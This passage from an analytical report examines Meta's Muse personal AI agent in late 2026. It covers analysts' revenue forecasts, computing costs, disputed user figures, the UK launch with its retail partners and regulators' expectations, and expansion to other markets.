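| Paying users | 115 million | 30 million | – |
| Revenue per paying user | $243 | $360 | – |

Oppenheimer's forecast implies about 1.9 billion users, since 115 million paying users are 6% of the total. Dividing $28 billion by 115 million gives $243 a year per paying user, or about $20 a month. That is the price of the cheaper plan in the iPhone app, so the forecast seems to assume that nearly everyone who pays chooses that plan, and it leaves almost nothing for fees on purchases.

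The price is plausible, but Oppenheimer's user figure is implausibly high. It is about 190 times the number of people who had set up Muse by 21 October (just over 10 million), five times the population of the US and Canada, and more than half of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day. To reach it by the end of 2027, Muse would have to add 4.4 million users a day for 14 months, compared with roughly 280,000 US downloads a day in early October. Even that growth would bring in less than $28 billion during 2027, because someone who subscribes in December pays for only one month that year. Under the same assumptions, October's 10 million users would include 600,000 subscribers and bring in $146 million a year.

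The reported year may be wrong, since Citi expects almost the same revenue in 2030. Reaching it by then would still require very fast growth, with about 1.2 million new users a day if Muse needs 1.9 billion.

Jefferies outlined a scenario in which Muse could earn $10.8 billion in "annualized" revenue if it had 1 billion users by the end of 2027 and at least 3% of them paid. That figure takes revenue from a period around the end of 2027 and scales it up to a full year, so Muse would earn less than that in 2027 itself. At 3%, it amounts to $360 a year per paying user, or $30 a month. Payers would average that much if about one in eight had the $100 plan and the rest had the $20 plan.

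The share of users who pay matters as much as the number of users, since revenue doubles if 6% subscribe instead of 3%. When Jefferies published its scenario, nobody had used Muse for more than two weeks, so there was hardly any evidence for either percentage.

Meta's $190 billion gain in value also implies a demanding profit forecast. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of a large technology company's annual profit, the gain would correspond to an extra $7.6 billion of profit a year. To earn all of that from Muse, Meta would have to keep 70% of the revenue in the Jefferies scenario as profit, which would be difficult for a product with high computing costs.

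### How Meta plans to charge

Zuckerberg set out Meta's plan on 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Muse should be free for most people, and the revenue would come from four sources:

- Businesses would pay Meta a fee on purchases that Muse helps to complete.
- People who want the most advanced models or more tokens would subscribe.
- Business owners who want extra features, and companies whose staff use Muse at work, would also subscribe.
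- People could choose to let Muse improve the content and advertisements they see on Meta's other apps.

The last of these could increase advertising revenue without putting advertisements in Muse. But it would break Meta's launch promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems if people did not have to opt in.

When Zuckerberg described the plan, he did not say how many people had subscribed. Alexandr Wang had told Axios at the launch that subscriptions from "power users" help cover the cost of computing, a smaller role than Gawrelski gave them. Few people are likely to use up the free allowance, which is good for adoption but gives most users little reason to pay.

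Meta has much higher hopes for fees. Zuckerberg said Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and Muse should eventually earn more because of the shopping already taking place. He later clarified that the existing figure was what those apps, not Muse itself, earn from people who use Muse.

Subscriptions alone could not produce as much as Meta expects. The Jefferies scenario comes to $10.80 a year per user, including those who pay nothing, and Oppenheimer's forecast comes to about $15. Meta's expectation applies to Americans, who bring in more revenue than users elsewhere, but the gap is still very large, and nearly all of it would have to come from fees.

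Meta has not announced a rate for the fee. If it were 5%, Meta would need $6,000 of purchases a year to earn $300 from one person. Based on Adobe's total, Americans spent about $950 per adult online during the two-month 2025 holiday season. Even if they shopped at that pace all year and bought everything through Muse, each adult would spend only about $5,700. Flights and hotels would add to that amount, and a 10% fee would halve the purchases needed, but Muse would still have to handle a large part of what people buy.

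Current sales are far below that level. If agents sold as much every day as Stripe recorded over the Black Friday weekend, their sales would be about $1.8 billion a year. A 5% fee on those sales would bring in about $90 million, or $9 for each of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by October.

Collecting the fee may also be difficult. Osmonbekov describes it as a charge to businesses when Muse helps to complete a sale, but Muse often buys through the ordinary websites of shops that have no agreement with Meta, and Meta has no obvious way to bill them. It could make agreements with large platforms such as Shopify, or offer better service to shops that pay. Some shops might respond by blocking Muse, as Amazon did for other reasons.

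PYMNTS was similarly skeptical in September. It argued that Muse costs more to run than a chatbot and that most users will stay on the free tier, so Meta would have to pay for the computing with a $100 plan and merchant fees that few people had tested. It also questioned whether people would trust Meta enough to use its agent. Adoption since then has weakened the point about trust, but it is still unclear whether the plan and fees will cover the computing.

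### Why more users can mean larger losses

An additional user adds little to the cost of running a social network, but an agent costs more because each errand can take dozens of steps. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" for now. Meta starts paying as soon as someone uses Muse, but it may not collect a subscription or fee from that person until much later, if ever.

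A simple calculation shows what this does to Meta's finances. **Assume** that each user costs Meta an average of $5 a month in computing. This number is invented for the example, since Meta has not published the real one. Suppose also that 3% of users pay $20 a month and that there are no fees yet. The monthly result is:

users × (0.03 × $20 − cost per user)

Each user brings in an average of 60 cents a month and costs $5, so Meta loses $4.40 a month on each one.

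| Users | Assumed cost per user | Monthly cost | Monthly revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $5.00 | $50 million | $6 million | –$44 million |
| 100 million | $5.00 | $500 million | $60 million | –$440 million |
| 1 billion | $5.00 | $5 billion | $600 million | –$4.4 billion |
| 1 billion | $0.50 | $500 million | $600 million | +$100 million |

With 10 million users, the loss would be trivial for a company with revenue of more than $21 billion a month. With a billion users, it would be about $13 billion a quarter, as much as Meta's operating profit for the third quarter. Gaining users faster would only make Meta reach that loss sooner.

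The last row shows the effect of cutting the cost to a tenth. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Zuckerberg said this would make Muse profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". One way to cut the cost is distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Meta plans to use distillation to build smaller models for personal agents.

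The actual cost could be far above or below the assumed $5. Many people who set up Muse rarely use it and cost Meta almost nothing. But a person using the whole free allowance would consume about 430 million tokens a month, which would cost Meta $43 even at 10 cents per million.

A tenfold gain in efficiency also might not reduce the cost per user tenfold. If Muse improved enough that people gave it three times as much work, the cost in the example would fall only to $1.50, and Meta would still lose 90 cents a month on each user. Zuckerberg said the more capable Muse Wonder model had already increased engagement. Higher engagement is good for adoption and future fees, but it also increases the computing Meta has to pay for.

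### Whether Meta can afford to wait

Zuckerberg said the rest of the business is strong enough to fund Muse's growth until it makes money. Meta's third-quarter results mostly support this. Revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, above analysts' expectations, and the shares gained more than 5% in after-hours trading (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Costs rose by 68%, much faster than revenue, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). Most of that fall came from a $9.9 billion charge for Meta's settlement with the states, which was unrelated to AI. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 35%, but costs would still have risen by 36%, faster than revenue.

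Capital spending was $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion, so its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was about –$2.1 billion. Meta doesn't say how much of the spending is for Muse. The same data centres also train its models and run its advertising systems. If Muse does worse than expected, Meta could limit its losses by using the spare capacity for those or selling it to other businesses.

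Meta is also moving money to AI from Reality Labs, its division for virtual reality and smart glasses. It expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to a Chinese technology news site (杨, 2026). If Meta spent all of the $3 billion to $4 billion difference on Muse, it would cover a year of losses on about 57 million to 76 million users, at the assumed cost of $5 per user a month.

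## November: 11 million users and the launch in Britain

*Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada. About three weeks earlier, Sensor Tower had estimated 10.9 million downloads. The small difference is much more likely to mean that the 11 million was already out of date when the article appeared than that growth had almost stopped.

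### The origin of the 11 million figure

Ingham, writing for the British magazine Business Matters, gives no source for the 11 million figure, and Meta declined to comment on its plans for Britain. But the article's other details about Muse, including the free tier, the fee on purchases and the quarter of users who shop, match what Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October, so the figure may well date from the same week.

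Zuckerberg's figure of "more than 10 million" counted people who had set up accounts, Veiga reported. Sensor Tower's 10.9 million, which rounds to 11 million, counted downloads. Both figures covered the same two countries, the only ones where Muse was then available.

If the 11 million was a new count in November, Muse must have grown very slowly:

| If the 11 million counts | Earlier figure | Gain per day up to 9 November |
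|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 10.9 million, about 19 October | About 5,000 |
| People who had set up Muse | More than 10 million, 21 October | No more than about 53,000 |

In early October, Muse gained about 278,000 downloads a day in the US alone. A fall to 5,000 a day would be a 98% drop, and no other evidence suggests one. Faisal reported that Muse had passed 20 million downloads by late November. Even if it reached that total only on Black Friday, 27 November, it gained an average of 233,000 a day after 19 October. At that pace, it would have had nearly 16 million downloads by 9 November. Some of the growth would have come from newly opened countries, but even if those countries accounted for a third of it, the US and Canada would have had about 14 million downloads.

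The second row is less absurd but still hard to believe. An average of about 230,000 people a day set up Muse in its first six weeks, so 53,000 a day would be a drop of more than three quarters while downloads were still growing quickly.

The figure could also be a monthly count, meaning the number of different people who used Muse in the previous 30 days. That would be possible with 14 million downloads, many of them recent. But Ingham doesn't call it a monthly figure, and Meta had used other measures for Muse until then. Meta also doesn't seem to have announced a new total. More than two weeks later, Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) still cited the October figure of 10 million people.

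Somebody most likely rounded Sensor Tower's estimate of downloads and called them users. If so, the statement was true but out of date, since at October's pace Muse would have passed 11 million downloads within about a day of the estimate. It doesn't show that growth slowed, or how many people were using Muse in November. In October, only about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on a given day.

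### The British launch

Meta launched Muse in the United Kingdom on Tuesday 24 November, 11 weeks after the American launch and three days before Black Friday. Users must be over 18. They can use the iPhone and Android apps, the website or WhatsApp, and payments go through Stripe's Link, as in the US. Muse is free, with optional paid plans.

Meta says that users must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). GeekRadar distinguishes this approval from the permissions to connect a shop and to read an inbox. Someone could therefore connect Sainsbury's to repeat a grocery order without giving Muse access to any email.

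The main difference from the American launch was the number of shops that had agreed to take part. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) counts 14 retail and travel partners. They include:

- the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Ocado, and Marks & Spencer, which sells both food and clothes
- the electronics chain Currys and the general retailer Argos
- the fashion sellers ASOS, JD Sports and Debenhams Group
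- the airline easyJet and the rail ticket seller Trainline.

With some partners, Muse can open a customer's linked account to find a booking or repeat an order. With others, it browses the website as a person would. The partnerships reduce the risk that a shop's security software will block Muse or that the shop will refuse it access, as Amazon did in the US. They may also help Meta earn money, because it plans to charge a fee on purchases and needs someone to bill.

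Retailers have a reason to join early. The research company Gartner forecasts that AI agents will complete a fifth of all online purchases by 2030, as Ingham notes, but agents still placed less than 1% of online orders in late November. In a September survey of 1,000 British small business owners by Small Business Britain and Alibaba.com, only 5% regularly used agentic AI tools. The survey asked about use at work, however, and people may be quicker to try an agent for their own shopping.

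### "Millions" of people in Britain

Meta's country director for the UK presented the launch as opening a personal agent to millions of Britons. AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026), a summary of the launch coverage, points out that this is not a count of users. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, most of whom could install Muse, so "millions" is a modest figure for the people who gained access, though it would be a remarkable number of users for the first week.

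There don't appear to be any public estimates of British downloads yet, or a confirmed position on the British charts. The American launch, with about 2 million to 2.5 million downloads in the first 11 days, gives a rough standard for judging future estimates. The UK has about a fifth as many people as the US, so an equally strong start would have brought 400,000 to 500,000 downloads by 4 December, and about 2 million by early January.

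The British launch had two possible advantages over the American one, because people had been hearing about Muse for 11 weeks and well-known shops supported it from the first day. A possible disadvantage was that several companies offered agents by late November, whereas Muse was a new kind of product when the most enthusiastic Americans first tried it.

App downloads will probably be a worse measure of adoption in Britain than in America. WhatsApp is the usual way to send a message in Britain, whereas many Americans rely on the messaging app that came with their phone. If British users are more likely to talk to Muse in WhatsApp, more of them will never install the Muse app, and firms such as Sensor Tower won't count them.

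### What the law requires of Muse

Four British regulators deal with agents like Muse. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, and Ofcom regulates communications. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

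The four regulators had prepared for Muse before it arrived. In early October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle data, and that it would look at agents next. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 30 October, the regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents. They did not need a new law to act against Meta.

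Consumer law has the most direct consequences for how Meta presents Muse. On launch day, the CMA (2026) set out what it expects of companies that offer agents:

- They must tell people about the risks and limitations when they sign up, and again when the information matters for a decision.
- They must explain what happens when a user gives the agent more access or more freedom to act alone, and make those settings easy to change.
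- Their terms must be fair, match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

If Meta advertised Muse as a reliable shopper, it could not hide a clause in the terms that makes the customer responsible for every mistake Muse makes, such as ordering the wrong television. The CMA reasons that the supplier always knows far more than the customer about how an agent works, so the supplier should understand the risks and act on them.

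The data protection duties also protect people who have never installed Muse. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public is affected because when someone lets Muse read their email, it also reads messages from their friends, doctor and employer, who have not agreed to this.

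Financial rules may apply too. The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch. Companies must work out whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice, financial promotions or payments. Calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Buying a pair of shoes through Link probably raises few difficulties, because Stripe handles the payment. An agent that recommended a savings account and moved money into it would come much closer to providing a regulated service.

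### Whether regulators changed Muse or delayed it

Meta changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA, which said the new terms were fairer for consumers. Radar Digital notes that the CMA did not say which clauses had changed or formally approve Muse. Radar Digital's headline says the CMA "required" the changes, but the CMA said only that Meta made them after discussions. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice and could take action later.

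Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, which will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback. The ICO could learn things about Muse that no market research firm knows, although it has not promised to publish them.

Both changes concern the contract and the supervision, and neither regulator described a change to what Muse can do. The separate approval for each purchase suits the CMA's demand for user control, but Meta didn't add it for Britain, because Muse already had to ask before buying anything in the US.

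It is less clear whether the regulators affected the date. The CMA said it had been talking to Meta for several weeks, since Meta told it about the planned launch. On 9 November, Ingham expected Muse in Britain within weeks, and it arrived 15 days later, so there is no sign of a late postponement. However, Meta had already opened Muse in Mexico, Singapore and Japan. Britain shares a language with the US, so translation can't be why it came after Mexico and Japan. Talks with regulators and negotiations with 14 partners may each have taken up some of that time. Meta also had a commercial reason to be ready for Black Friday.

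On 16 November, the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about the agents coming to Britain, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The quoted passage doesn't name the companies, so it doesn't show whether the complaint applied to Meta.

Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, is more critical of the government. It had no published position on agents that use public services for citizens, and Loosemore fears that technology companies will set the rules if it waits. This could affect how useful Muse becomes in Britain. People might want an agent to handle tedious tasks like renewing a driving licence or dealing with a tax form, but a mistake there could be much more serious than ordering the wrong pair of shoes.

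### Unintended actions

British press coverage also dwelt on the risks. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) connected the launch to continuing security concerns about the data Muse may access. But there are few well-documented cases of Muse doing something its user did not intend. The clearest is still the case of Matt Robb, the Toronto man whose agent arranged for a stranger to collect a keyboard from his building.

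The approval rules Meta describes for Britain might not have prevented this. According to Radar Digital, Muse needs authorization for important steps such as making purchases and sending emails. Robb was selling something, and his standing permission for Muse to answer Facebook Marketplace messages covered more than he realized.

The CMA and ICO address this problem in their joint advice to consumers, which recommends starting with the most limited mode and checking whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. The advice is sensible, but people often accept default settings, so the way Meta explains each permission probably matters more. The regulators have also opened an online form where people can describe their experiences with Muse and other agents. The responses could show the range of problems but not how common they are, because people with complaints are more likely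 to fill in the form.

Download figures show no effect from such cases, but they are too coarse to rule one out. If a news story about an agent's mistake cut downloads from 233,000 a day by 20% for a week, Muse would lose about 326,000 downloads, which is less than 2% of its 20 million total and too few to notice in a rounded figure. The best figures on daily use are from 16 and 21 October, too early to show whether existing users became more cautious in November.

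### Downloads and rankings after October

Muse's downloads nearly doubled between about 19 October and late November, from 10.9 million to more than 20 million. Growth sped up from early October's average of 278,000 downloads a day if Muse passed 20 million before about 21 November, but slowed by about a sixth if it did so on Black Friday.

In the second case, American downloads must have slowed even more, because the later total probably includes Mexico, Japan and other new markets. Some slowing would be normal for an app that had already reached the people most eager to try it. Britain hardly affects the comparison, since even 150,000 British downloads by 27 November would have been less than 1% of the total.

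The latest reported US ranking also comes from late November. The Guardian's launch coverage, as AiSeek summarizes it, ranked Muse first on Google's US app chart. This may mean that Muse was leading the chart about two months after it first reached the top, or it may refer to that earlier success. A ranking for early December would be more useful, since Black Friday advertising and holiday shopping apps can disrupt the charts for a week or two.

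Muse placed 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday. That share doesn't show how well Muse did in Britain either, because it had been available there for only three days when the sales began.

### Where Muse is available

Meta opened Muse in the European Union on 7 December, as it announced in *Meet Muse* (2026). The announcement's examples were booking a ski weekend in the French Alps, finding clothes in Milan from videos the user had saved on Instagram, and buying handmade gifts in Berlin. All involve spending money, which fits Meta's plan to earn most of its revenue from purchases.

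| Opened | Market | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | United States | 340 million |
| By 22 September | Canada | 40 million |
| By 9 November | Mexico, Singapore and Japan | 260 million |
| 24 November | United Kingdom | 70 million |
| By 26 November | Australia | 28 million |
| 7 December | European Union | 450 million |

The EU launch increased the population of these markets by about 60%, to nearly 1.2 billion. It came too late to affect any of the download totals above. But from December, a rise in worldwide downloads could come entirely from Europe, even if American interest is falling, so estimates for single countries will be more informative than the worldwide total.

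Muse reached Europe 90 days after its launch, a short delay by Meta's standards. Threads arrived there five months after its American launch, and Meta AI took about a year and a half, partly because of a dispute over using Europeans' posts for training.

Most of the world's population still lives outside these markets. The reported launches don't include India or Brazil, two of WhatsApp's largest markets, or China, which blocks Meta's main apps. Meta may also have opened Muse in a few countries that the reports don't list.

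Local rules and the search for partners may explain some of the remaining gaps, but computing capacity is probably the most general constraint. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Meta was building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, Сизов reported. Muse is already available in markets with more people than that, though only a small share of them use it. Opening it in India would more than double the population with access and could greatly increase Meta's computing costs.
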